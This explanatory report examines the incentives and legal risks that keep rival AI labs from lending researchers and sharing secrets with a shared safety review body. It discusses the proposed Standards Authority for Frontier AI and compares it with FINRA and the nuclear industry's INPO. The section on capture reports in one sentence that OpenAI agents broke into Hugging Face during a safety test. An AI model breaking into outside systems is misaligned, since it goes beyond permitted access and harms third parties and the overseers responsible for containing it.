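# Seconded staff and intellectual property in industry-run AI safety review bodies

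## What a shared AI safety reviewer needs from rival firms, and why they hold back

A review body is an organisation that several competing firms fund or run to set safety standards, test products or examine one another's practices. American nuclear operators and offshore oil companies have set up such bodies, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan one for AI, called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have the most at stake.

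A shared reviewer needs people who understand the models it reviews, and most of them work for the companies under review. It usually gets them through secondment, the temporary loan of an employee (the secondee) to another organisation. It also needs information that its members treat as trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A recipe, a list of suppliers or a record of failed experiments can qualify.

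Firms are reluctant to lend staff or share intellectual property. Some of this reluctance is self-interest, but most of the reasons would trouble even a lab whose managers wanted the review body to succeed.

### Why the reviewers have to come from the labs

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways competing labs could cooperate. They could run common tests on one another's models, report accidents and near misses, and exchange alignment methods (techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend). They could also share computing power for safety work, write technical standards, and pause development if a model crossed an agreed danger threshold. Felstead mainly considers labs working together directly, but much the same list would apply to a shared review body.

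If a model does badly on a test of whether it could help an amateur break into a power company's network, it may lack the skill. The tester may also have written poor instructions, allowed too few attempts, or not known that a little further training would bring the skill out. People who train frontier models face this question constantly and have a sense of the answer, which most outsiders lack because few of them have trained a model on that scale. Similarly, an engineer who has worked on a lab's security knows who can copy a model and which alarms staff ignore.

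The body would struggle to hire such people outright, partly because of pay. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Meta had hired Ruoming Pang away from Apple with a package worth more than $200 million, a report that Felstead cites as a sign of how fast pay is climbing. One star's package is weak evidence of what an ordinary senior researcher earns, but a body funded by membership fees could not match such offers. A researcher who leaves a lab for good also knows how it trained models only up to the day of leaving, and in this field such knowledge goes out of date within months. A secondee arrives with current knowledge, which is also why a lab gives up more by lending one.

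### What a rival could do with the knowledge

The material a reviewer asks for ranges from things that would barely help a competitor to most of what the company owns. The table lists these items from least to most useful to a rival, except for release plans, whose value depends on timing.

| Knowledge | What a rival gains | Why a reviewer wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Little, since labs publish many scores at launch | To judge whether a model is fit for release |
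| Test methods | Some saved work, and a hint of what the lab is looking for | To check that a score means what it appears to mean |
| Safeguards and their weaknesses | Ideas for its own defences; a criminal would gain far more | To find the holes before outsiders do |
| Training methods | Months of experiments it need not run | To understand why a model behaves as it does |
| Model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) | The finished product, without the cost of training it | Seldom needs a copy; supervised access is usually enough |
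| Release plans | A great deal before a launch, almost nothing after it | To schedule tests in time |

Release plans are a form of competitively sensitive information, which means facts that would let rivals align their conduct, such as release dates, prices, costs or research plans. A lab can have legal as well as commercial reasons for keeping such information from competitors.

The order near the top is open to dispute. A firm with no frontier model would gain most from stolen weights. A rival frontier lab already has a comparable model and could hardly sell somebody else's without attracting notice, but it could quietly adopt a training method. If the members of a review body are all frontier labs, training methods are probably the secret most at risk, and a person can remember a training method but not a model's weights.

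Recent lawsuits give some idea of how closely companies guard this knowledge. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), sued OpenAI for trade-secret theft in September 2025. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, the claim had narrowed by the end to a recruiting presentation to OpenAI in which an xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, allegedly revealed how xAI refined its Grok 4 model. The alleged secrets concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and other techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. xAI has also challenged a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what goes into training their models. A district court refused to block the law, and in July 2026 the state was asking a federal appeals court to uphold that refusal, according to *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* (Weld, 2026).

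Companies also see risk in sharing the information in the table's milder rows. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over hardware secrets and listed testing methodologies among the things OpenAI allegedly took. It added product strategy, costs, sales and personnel information in a filing of 30 November, according to Mekelburg's *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*. OpenAI denies the allegations.

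Li supposedly gave away xAI's methods in a talk, and much technical knowledge spreads this way. A lab's documents record the settings that worked, but they seldom record the ones that failed, why somebody stopped trying, or what a training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong. Economists call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that its holder can use but cannot fully write down. A review body needs this knowledge, which is why it asks firms for researchers as well as written procedures.

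Tacit knowledge also raises an awkward legal question, because nobody can hand it back. In *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), a California appeals court held that a firm does not misappropriate secrets merely by hiring someone who remembers a competitor's business. The court reasoned that punishing employees for using their own knowledge would amount to a retroactive ban on competing. But Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* reports OpenAI's complaint that Apple's employment agreements cover practically everything non-public that an employee learns, whether or not it is a trade secret.

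### The firm's reasons for refusing

When a lab lends a senior researcher to a review body, the most obvious thing it loses is that person's work. Senior researchers are valuable partly because they make decisions that other people are waiting for, so the absence of one can hold up a team. A replacement needs months to learn the project. In a race where being early is worth a great deal, those months are the largest loss the lab can be certain of.

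Secondees can leak confidential information without meaning to. A secondee who thinks a proposed test is poor will want to explain why, and the natural way to do that is to describe how their own firm works, in front of rivals' staff. After a year of such conversations, the secondee may not know what they have disclosed, and their employer will not know either.

A secondee may also not return, since a year's secondment shows several competitors how good the person is. California voids agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor, and since January 2024 employers there have had to tell staff that such clauses are void. Many people already move between technology firms. OpenAI says that 400 Apple employees have joined it, according to *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026), an explainer published by bdnews24. Apple's contracts bar former employees from recruiting their old colleagues for one year,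 and OpenAI is challenging even that restriction in court. A lab that fears poaching therefore has few dependable contractual defences, though it can sue over trade secrets. Plaintiffs across all industries filed a record 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024, according to figures that Mondaq takes from the legal-data firm Lex Machina.

A less obvious worry is contamination, which occurs when someone on a firm's staff has learned a rival's secrets and the rival can therefore claim the firm used them, whether or not it did. Secondment makes this almost inevitable, because the researcher spends a year reading other labs' test reports and then goes back to building models that compete with theirs.

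The closest real case comes from counterclaims that OpenAI filed on 27 November 2026 in Apple's lawsuit. An engineer left Apple for OpenAI, stayed six months until June, and returned to Apple. He was not on secondment, but like a secondee he worked at a rival and then went back. OpenAI alleges that he sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. It also alleges that he presented OpenAI's projects to Apple executives in July at Apple's request, as reported by WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026). Apple says it has policies against using former employers' information and has found no evidence for the claim. No court has ruled on it, and the trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027.

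The xAI case offers labs some comfort about this fear. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed the suit in February 2026, finding that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but had not shown any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI tried again with its account of Li's presentation. Lin dismissed that claim in June, this time with prejudice, which means that xAI cannot refile it (Chen, 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*).

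The judge reasoned that xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that Li was disclosing secrets, and that even if he was, OpenAI had only listened. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used a secret, and she held that "passive receipt" does not count as acquiring one. On that reasoning, a lab does nothing unlawful just by taking back a researcher who remembers what the other labs showed them.

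A lab's lawyers would still have good reason to hesitate. OpenAI benefited from xAI's inability to prove what OpenAI knew. An employer that sends a researcher to examine rivals' confidential work could hardly claim ignorance afterwards, so a rival would need to prove only that the lab had used something. Winning is also expensive. OpenAI asked for $1,041,859.90 in legal fees, which it described as a conservative part of what it had spent. The court refused on 30 September, finding that xAI's allegations had fallen short but were not "objectively specious" (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*). The dispute also continued after June, because xAI gave notice in July that it would appeal (Blumberg, *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*).

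OpenAI has already accepted restrictions because of Apple's lawsuit, though no jury has heard the case. On 14 October a judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Apple's allegations go far beyond information carried in memory. They include a retained laptop and a request that job candidates bring "actual parts" to interviews, and a well-run secondment would involve nothing of the kind. But a lab in the middle of building a model would dread an injunction like the one Apple sought, whatever the eventual verdict.

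Firms can protect themselves by keeping people who have been exposed to a rival's work away from sensitive projects. OpenAI claims that Apple makes its suppliers identify workers with Apple experience who are on OpenAI projects, and that Apple then tries to keep anyone with OpenAI experience off further Apple work. But if a lab treated its own returning secondee this way, it would lose the researcher for much longer than the one-year loan.

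A related hazard is legal discovery, the stage before an American trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. Apple now says it has identified at least 481 stolen trade secrets, and its lawyers call what discovery has produced so far "the tip of the iceberg". A review body would generate the kind of documents lawyers look for, such as a frank memo by an expert from a competing lab on where a model's safeguards fail. Someone suing the model's developer over an accident would want that memo, which would not exist if the developer had stayed out of the review.

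The last reason firms hold back is that if a secondee improves a common test, every member can use it, including members that sent nobody. In a 2019 passage that Felstead quotes, Amanda Askell and colleagues described the safety race as a collective action problem in which all the firms would be better off cooperating, yet each believes it does better by defecting. Felstead adds that fear of competition law may deter labs from joint safety work even where the legal risk is small. The collective action problem would remain even without that fear.

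### The arithmetic of a single loan

The figures in this example are invented. Five firms each consider lending one senior researcher to a review body for a year. For the lender, the loan costs:

- $3 million in pay
- $20 million in delay to its own work
- $10 million in expected leak losses, from a 2% risk of a leak that would cost $500 million

That makes $33 million. Against this is the risk that governments might shut down the whole industry after an accident, which would cost each firm $4 billion. The researcher's work at the review body cuts the chance of a shutdown by half a percentage point, so the loan is worth $20 million to each of the five firms, or $100 million to the group.

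The group would gain a net $67 million, but the lender would lose a net $13 million, so it refuses. The other four firms face the same calculation and refuse too.

An agreement that each firm will lend a researcher if the others do will not hold on its own. Suppose the benefits add up, so that five loans cut the chance of a shutdown by 2.5 percentage points. Each firm then gains $100 million, pays $33 million and is $67 million better off. But a firm that quietly kept its researcher while the other four lent theirs would gain $80 million and pay nothing. Holding back is worth an extra $13 million whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

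The firm's refusal is fairly robust to the chosen numbers. Even with no risk of a leak, the loan would cost the firm $23 million and bring it a benefit of only $20 million. The claim that the group would gain is less certain, because nobody can measure how much one researcher lowers the odds of a shutdown. If the true figure were a tenth of a point, the loan would be worth only $20 million to all five firms combined, and refusing would be the right choice for everyone. The group breaks even at 0.165 points and the lender at 0.825. Between those values, a firm serves its own interests by refusing a loan that would benefit the industry, which is the free-rider problem.

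The calculation leaves out the costs of contamination and discovery, which would make the lender even more reluctant. It also leaves out any gain to the other four firms. If a leak went to one of them, part of the lender's $500 million loss would be that firm's gain, so the cost to the group would be lower than the cost to the lender.

### Why an obligation to lend brings the wrong people

The members might require every firm to lend the review body one senior researcher, but each firm would still decide whom to send.

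Suppose, again with invented figures, that the firm has a second employee with the same job title who is between projects and has not worked on a major training run for two years. This person earns $1 million, their absence causes $2 million of delay, and the expected loss from leaks is $1 million because they know little that is current. Lending them therefore costs the firm $4 million. They are also a much weaker reviewer and cut the chance of a shutdown by only a twentieth of a percentage point, which is worth $2 million to the lender and $10 million to all five firms together.

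| Person lent | Cost to lender | Benefit to lender | Lender's net result | Net result for all five firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher the body needs | $33M | $20M | −$13M | +$67M |
| The researcher the firm can spare | $4M | $2M | −$2M | +$6M |

A firm that must lend somebody will send the second person and lose $2 million instead of $13 million. This complies with the rule, but the group loses more than nine-tenths of the benefit.

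Stricter wording would help only a little. The body can insist on a job title, a doctorate or ten years' service, but only the firm knows which of its people matter this year. The deeper problem is that recent knowledge of training, authority over a live project and memory of many failed experiments make someone a good reviewer but also make the firm reluctant to lend them. Their absence would disrupt its work, and they could reveal its secrets in conversation.

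The habit can also reinforce itself. Once researchers notice that their employer lends out the people it can do without, they start to see an invitation to join the review body as a sign that the firm doesn't value them much. Able researchers then have a reason to decline, even when the firm would have agreed to second them.

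## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI: the plan of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be a self-regulatory organisation, a body run and funded by an industry to make and enforce rules for its members. Such bodies usually answer to a government agency. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which revealed the plan on 24 September 2026, reported that this one would not. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but at the start of December it was still a plan.

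Most of what outsiders know about the Standards Authority comes from unnamed people who spoke to a single publication. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed that publication's report for the technology site TNW and noted that TNW had not verified it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's name, its functions and the candidates for its top jobs are unconfirmed and may change.

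### From an essay to a body without the government

The plan goes back to *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. He proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Labs would at first share new models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test models for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or try to get round their safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the American market. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

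Hassabis wanted most of the money to come from industry, so that the body could hire first-rate technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. He did not propose that labs second their own staff to it. The body would still begin by developing its tests "in consultation with Frontier Labs". Later it would write held-out tests, which the labs would not have seen and so could not train their models to pass.

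The essay says only that the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described a board with an independent majority and seats for industry, government and open-source developers. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

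The labs had a new reason to want a standing body with published tests. In June the Trump administration had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners at first. Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that the chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft were among those who praised the proposal for such a body.

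Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a tougher body, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The present plan is therefore closer to Hassabis's proposal than to Amodei's, though it falls short of both.

The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the effort failed. Stan attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's report, adds that the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. The two explanations are compatible, and both come from the same original reporting. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find a consensus within the industry before the government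 got involved. Zuckerberg's objection showed that there was no such consensus, and the three companies went ahead on their own.

Hassabis, who proposed the review, has since given up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind, which would have to submit to it. In August he became chair of the lab and chief scientist of its parent company, AFP reported in *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

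### What the body would do

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four functions for the Authority. It would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out what the labs' existing voluntary promises require in practice, and set the qualifications that independent auditors need.

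The working group has not decided whether the Authority should also run its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work. Some members of the group think CAISI has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want the Authority to run additional evaluations. The group has not settled how the two would divide the work or whether they would duplicate each other's tests.

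These functions differ greatly in how many experts and how many secrets they would require. The companies have published no staffing plan, so the demands in the table are inferences from the nature of each task.

| Function | People the Authority would need | Secrets it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting outside testers | A few to arrange access and funding | Few, because the testers see the models |
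| Incident-reporting rules | Some who have dealt with real incidents | Few to write the rules; many if it also collects the reports |
| Spelling out voluntary promises | Some who know how labs work day to day | Accounts of what each lab does now |
| Auditor qualifications | Some with testing or audit experience | Almost none |
| Its own testing | Many, with up-to-date knowledge of training | Unreleased models, safeguards and launch dates |

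A lab could support the first four functions by sending a researcher to a committee for a few days a month. That person would still do most of their ordinary work and would see few secrets. Testing, the undecided function, would create a serious need for secondees because it requires full-time people who know how the newest models are built. Leaving testing to CAISI would make the Authority much easier to staff, but the Authority would then depend on an agency that some of the Authority's own planners consider too weak for the job.

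### Who would work there, and what they would see

The only names reported are for senior roles. For chief executive, the working group considered Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. For chair, it considered Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the AI testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. According to 李, nobody had yet approached some of these people.

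None of the six is on the current research staff of the three labs, but they could still have conflicts of interest. Christiano recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he would have a conflict if he advised the Authority on a disputed OpenAI test. Barnes would have one if the Authority set standards for outside testers, because METR is an outside tester. The usual remedy is recusal, in which a reviewer withdraws from a case where they or their employer has an interest. But the field has so few experts that frequent recusals could leave nobody qualified to decide.

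The reports do not state whether the Authority would hire its staff below that level, borrow them from members or rely on contractors. Hiring would avoid the problem of secondees returning to a rival lab after a year. But hired reviewers could still have a financial interest in a case, because researchers often own shares in the lab they have left. The Authority would have to make them sell those shares or keep them off that lab's cases.

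The terms of disclosure are also unsettled. Hassabis asked labs to share their models and encouraged them to publish technical details. He did not specify whether reviewers would receive a copy of a model's weights, get supervised access to them, or only be able to send the model questions and read its answers. He also did not discuss who inside the body could see the results. No rules on either point have become public for the Authority itself.

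His 30-day period leaves a different kind of gap, because "up to 30 days" sets a maximum, and a lab that handed over its model two days before launch would have complied. A longer period would give the testers more time, but each submission would reveal that a launch was near. If secondees from other labs worked in the same office, the Authority would need to hide even a model's arrival from them.

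### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by member fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses individual brokers and settles disputes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, oversees it.

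FINRA employs its own examiners to carry out routine inspections of brokers' records and offices. It can demand documents and testimony, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. FINRA brings in people from member firms mainly for individual disciplinary cases. The panel normally consists of a FINRA hearing officer and two people who work in the industry or have retired from it.

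The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals from its disciplinary decisions. A firm that loses at the SEC can appeal to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public must belong to FINRA, so it has thousands of members and no single broker can cripple it by leaving. The Standards Authority would start with three known backers. If they funded it equally, losing one would remove a third of its budget. An executive director who had to tell one of them that its model was unfit for release would know this.

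Hassabis's own version dealt with part of this problem, because review would have become compulsory, with government backing. The version now under discussion keeps the industry funding but drops the government supervision. Its enforcement powers are unknown. Members could agree by contract to fines or the publication of bad results, but the contract would not bind a company that hadn't signed it. Hassabis told Axios that the prestige of the "frontier" label would attract developers, but prestige is a much weaker inducement than the threat of losing a licence.

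FINRA's staffing model would also be hard to copy. An examiner who checks whether a broker kept clients' money separate from its own can learn the job from rules that change slowly, without recent trading experience, so FINRA can train much of its workforce itself. An AI review body would have to keep updating its knowledge from the labs, by hiring their staff, borrowing them or obtaining their internal documents.

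### The case for the plan

The best argument for the Authority is that the alternatives are slow. The executive order stalled, Congress made little progress before the November elections, and models improved in the meantime. A private body can start as soon as its founders agree, and Hassabis thought it should update its tests about every quarter. FINRA could hardly change its rules at that pace, since it has to send most of them to the SEC first. But the Authority can move quickly partly because nothing checks it, so it could also loosen a test within a week if its members found the test inconvenient.

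Supporters also argue that an industry body would have better experts, because labs may be more willing to help an organisation they trust than a government office. This is plausible for writing standards, since that work is mostly discussion among practitioners. It is less convincing for testing, because nobody has explained how the Authority would persuade labs to give up researchers they need.

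A private body need not follow civil-service pay scales, and it can buy computing time without waiting for Congress to approve the funds. It could probably outbid CAISI for able mid-career engineers, but probably not the labs for their most sought-after researchers. It might have more success offering those researchers secondments, which are short appointments with a route back to their old jobs.

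### Capture by the members

A regulator is captured when the firms it regulates steer it in their own interest. The Authority would risk this from the start because its members would pay for it, help choose its leaders and help write its first tests. Stan reports that Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised industry self-regulation in September.

Secondees would also have reasons to review rival companies' models unfairly. If an OpenAI employee on loan reviews an Anthropic model in March, and an Anthropic employee on loan reviews an OpenAI model in June, each has a reason to be lenient with the other. They could also be too harsh, to delay a competitor's launch, and an outsider would struggle to tell harshness from rigour.

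An independent board majority, held-out tests and accredited auditors could limit the members' influence, but no public document commits the Authority to any of them. The independent majority would make it harder for members to dismiss a chief executive they found difficult, the held-out tests would stop them from preparing for the questions, and the auditors could provide a second opinion. Hassabis suggested the first two, but for a federally supervised body. The Authority's own staff would also need access and expertise before they could write good held-out tests, so the members' influence would be greatest in the early years, when the Authority was establishing its practices.

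Government supervision would not solve the problem by itself. Both FINRA and the SEC examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage, and neither uncovered his fraud before he confessed in 2008. FINRA pointed out that he had run the fraud through his investment-advice business, which it had no authority to inspect. AI reviews can also be too narrow in scope. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the code-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety test. A review that begins a few weeks before a public release can miss harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it. Incident reports would reveal such a case afterwards if the lab noticed it and the rules required the lab to report it.

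李 reports a more general criticism from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry body that the three companies founded with Microsoft. This person doubted that such organisations solve much, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new one to respond to public worry. The criticism would be much weaker if the Authority published a result that cost a member money.

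### Costs for small and open developers

Some people in the industry fear that the Authority would become a barrier to entry. If preparing a model for review hypothetically cost $5 million, a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.025% of it on preparation, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 10%. The start-up would also lose more from a month's delay, because it may have only one product to sell.

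Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, also worry that their rivals would be writing the rules. A rule that assumes the developer can patch or switch off a released model would suit Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which run their main models on machines they control. It could amount to a ban on open models, because a developer cannot withdraw the weights once thousands of people have copied them.

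Hassabis replies that only models scoring above set thresholds on the body's benchmarks would count as frontier models, which would exempt those of most start-ups and universities. He would also give open-source developers a voice on the board. FINRA offers a precedent for sharing the cost, as it bases its fees partly on a firm's revenue and number of registered staff. Together, the exemption and a sliding scale of fees would address most of the worry about small firms.

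They do less for a capable open developer, which would have to undergo review because its models were good. Its competitors would help decide where the threshold was set and how often it changed. There is a real safety argument for including such models, since an open model with dangerous skills is harder to contain than a closed one. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that "shocked the world", according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Hassabis wanted his framework to apply to models from any country, whether open or closed. The body might have enforced that rule in the American market if it had the American government's power behind it, but three private companies could not require anything of Moonshot.

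### Meta stays outside

Meta is the most important American developer absent from the plan. According to 李, the working group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-model developers, though it might include them later if their models reached the threshold. The membership rules were undecided. Zuckerberg's opposition to the White House version makes an early application from Meta unlikely, though 李 does not report that Meta had refused to join.

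Meta does accept some joint commitments. On 29 September it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes the accord as voluntary. Signatories promise internal controls, a team to oversee them, an outside assessment and a board committee to receive the results. They also agree to meet regularly about safety standards, which raises a separate question about competition law. None of these commitments requires a company to let a body run by its rivals inspect its models.

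When the Paris call for AI safety and security appeared in November, Meta had not signed it. Companies that sign the declaration accept some independent testing. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, but Google, the Authority's third founder, had not, which limits what can be inferred about Meta from its absence.

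As a non-member, Meta would benefit from the work of any staff the three founders lent without lending its own, and this would make it harder for each founder to justify lending a valuable person. Supporters can reply that three of the leading labs are enough to begin with, and that customers or insurers might later insist on the Authority's approval. But the founders would have to support the Authority through its early years without knowing whether that would happen.

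At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first board-committee review by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The plan would have the Authority set auditors' qualifications, but Meta and the other signatories will have chosen their auditors before it does so unless it starts sooner than its founders expect.

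## Loaned reviewers in nuclear power, and the attempt to copy them in offshore oil

The founders of the Standards Authority have not announced whether rival labs would lend it reviewers. American nuclear operators have been lending reviewers for more than forty years to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit in Atlanta that inspects and grades every commercial nuclear plant in the country. INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and the chief executives of companies it inspects.

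The industry set up INPO in December 1979, nine months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission had just told the companies to set and police their own standards, in addition to obeying stricter federal ones. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 study of the industry after the accident, Rees wrote that the companies united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". One badly run plant could turn the public against all of them.

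### Who lends, and what they get back

INPO most recently described itself in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026. At the start of 2025 INPO had about 375 staff, of whom about 305 were permanent and the rest were on loans, which last 18 to 24 months. Borrowed people made up less than a fifth of all staff but about a third of technical staff, the same share as in INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). INPO also expected the industry to supply about 650 people during 2025 for short jobs, such as a single inspection.

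INPO has 22 members, so 70 long loans work out to about three per member, or slightly fewer because some of the borrowed staff come from abroad. To supply the same number, each of the three founders of the Standards Authority would have to lend about 23 people.

INPO expects its members to lend it employees. A company could comply by sending people it can spare, but it also has a reason to send good ones, because a loaned employee spends up to two years learning how other companies run their plants and then brings the best ideas home. Companies that don't lend staff miss this benefit.

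Some lenders pursue this benefit openly. Taiwan's state-owned power company, Taipower, posted an engineer to INPO partly to learn how American plants operate, maintain and improve their equipment. The engineer's duties included gathering information for Taipower's nuclear units when head office asked for it. A frontier lab would treat such instructions to a rival's secondee as a legal matter. The knowledge secondees bring home, which makes the loan worthwhile in nuclear power, would create the contamination problem in AI.

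A nuclear operator also loses less than an AI company would by lending staff for long periods. Reactors run for decades, and an engineer who returns after two years finds much the same pumps, valves and procedures. An AI researcher away for that long would find most of their old methods out of use.

INPO does not depend on any one loan, because about two-thirds of its technical staff are its own. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies, reported that it matched industry salaries and had therefore avoided the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors. A few INPO employees go on loan in the other direction. Jeff Place, its executive vice president for industry strategy, once helped run the reactors of the utility Xcel Energy on such an assignment, according to *Jeff Place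 on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

### A review at Point Beach

INPO keeps its reviews private, but in September 1990 it let an NRC engineer accompany one at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin. *Observation of INPO Evaluation Process at Point Beach Nuclear Plant* (Polich, 1991) describes the review stage by stage. The INPO team leader first spent a day at the plant and met its managers. INPO staff compiled the plant's operating record, the results of its last review and the utility's reports on what it had fixed since. Evaluators then wrote a plan for each area, such as maintenance, chemistry or radiation protection, and returned to the areas where the previous review had found problems.

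The team had 22 members, 18 of whom stayed for both weeks of the visit. Twenty years later the spill commission described a typical team as about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan, and the rest were employees of other utilities, borrowed for that one inspection. The commission wrote that these borrowed employees could not come from the utility being inspected, but INPO's 2007 report lists evaluators from the host utility among the people who joined its teams.

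At Point Beach the evaluators divided the whole plant among themselves and walked through it, including the high-radiation areas. They wrote each defect they saw on a blue index card. The maintenance evaluators then picked a sample of cards, usually 25 to 75, and gave plant staff a few days to explain what they already knew about each defect. A leaking valve mattered little if staff had already logged it and scheduled the repair, but an unrecorded leak meant they were probably bad at finding the plant's faults.

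The evaluators also followed repair jobs from start to finish, interviewed workers and managers, and compared notes every evening. They rarely interrupted, and Polich saw them wait a day or two before telling the plant that they had seen workers break procedure, because they wanted to know whether it was a lapse or a habit. NRC inspectors normally raise such problems on the spot. The evaluators would have spoken up at once only about an imminent danger.

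During the visit, the evaluators raised concerns but did not judge the plant. They presented each concern as the team's view, never as one person's, and avoided the word "finding". Back in Atlanta, other specialists and the department managers decided which concerns should become findings, and senior management had to agree to the report.

This procedure limits what a lent employee can do for or against a competitor. The employee could leave something out of their notes, but colleagues are watching the same plant and INPO's managers decide what goes in the report. The procedure also protects the employee, since an angry plant manager has no single visitor to blame. The number of members helps too, because any two of the 22 companies have few chances to trade leniency. By contrast, each of the Standard Authority's three founders could expect every visiting reviewer to come from one of the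 same two rivals.

About two weeks after the visit, a senior INPO executive and the team manager went back to present the results to the utility's top managers, who could correct errors. The utility then had to write a response to each finding, and INPO completed the report only once it accepted the responses. The utility reported its progress after six months and again six weeks before the next review.

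Polich thought the team was experienced and thorough, but had two reservations. INPO had no method for ensuring that its evaluators covered all its performance objectives. Their on-site notes were accurate but did not always convey how serious a problem was, which matters when managers in another city will base their decisions on them.

INPO still reviews each plant about every two years, but full inspections by 18 to 25 people now alternate with smaller visits. The smaller team starts at four and grows if the plant's record is poor. Between visits, INPO staff watch operating data from every plant for early signs of decline.

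### The grade and the closed meeting

Each review ends in a grade from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a plant whose margin of safety has shrunk substantially. The grades came out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives, and INPO says they reflect utility managers' own wish to know how they compared with the standard. At first, each chief executive was told only the grades of their own plants.

The chief executives now also learn one another's grades. The spill commission described an annual conference where INPO's president took only the chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. Any chief executive with a plant graded 4 had to explain the result there and then. At dinner, in front of all the guests, INPO congratulated only the plants graded 1, a grade that a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

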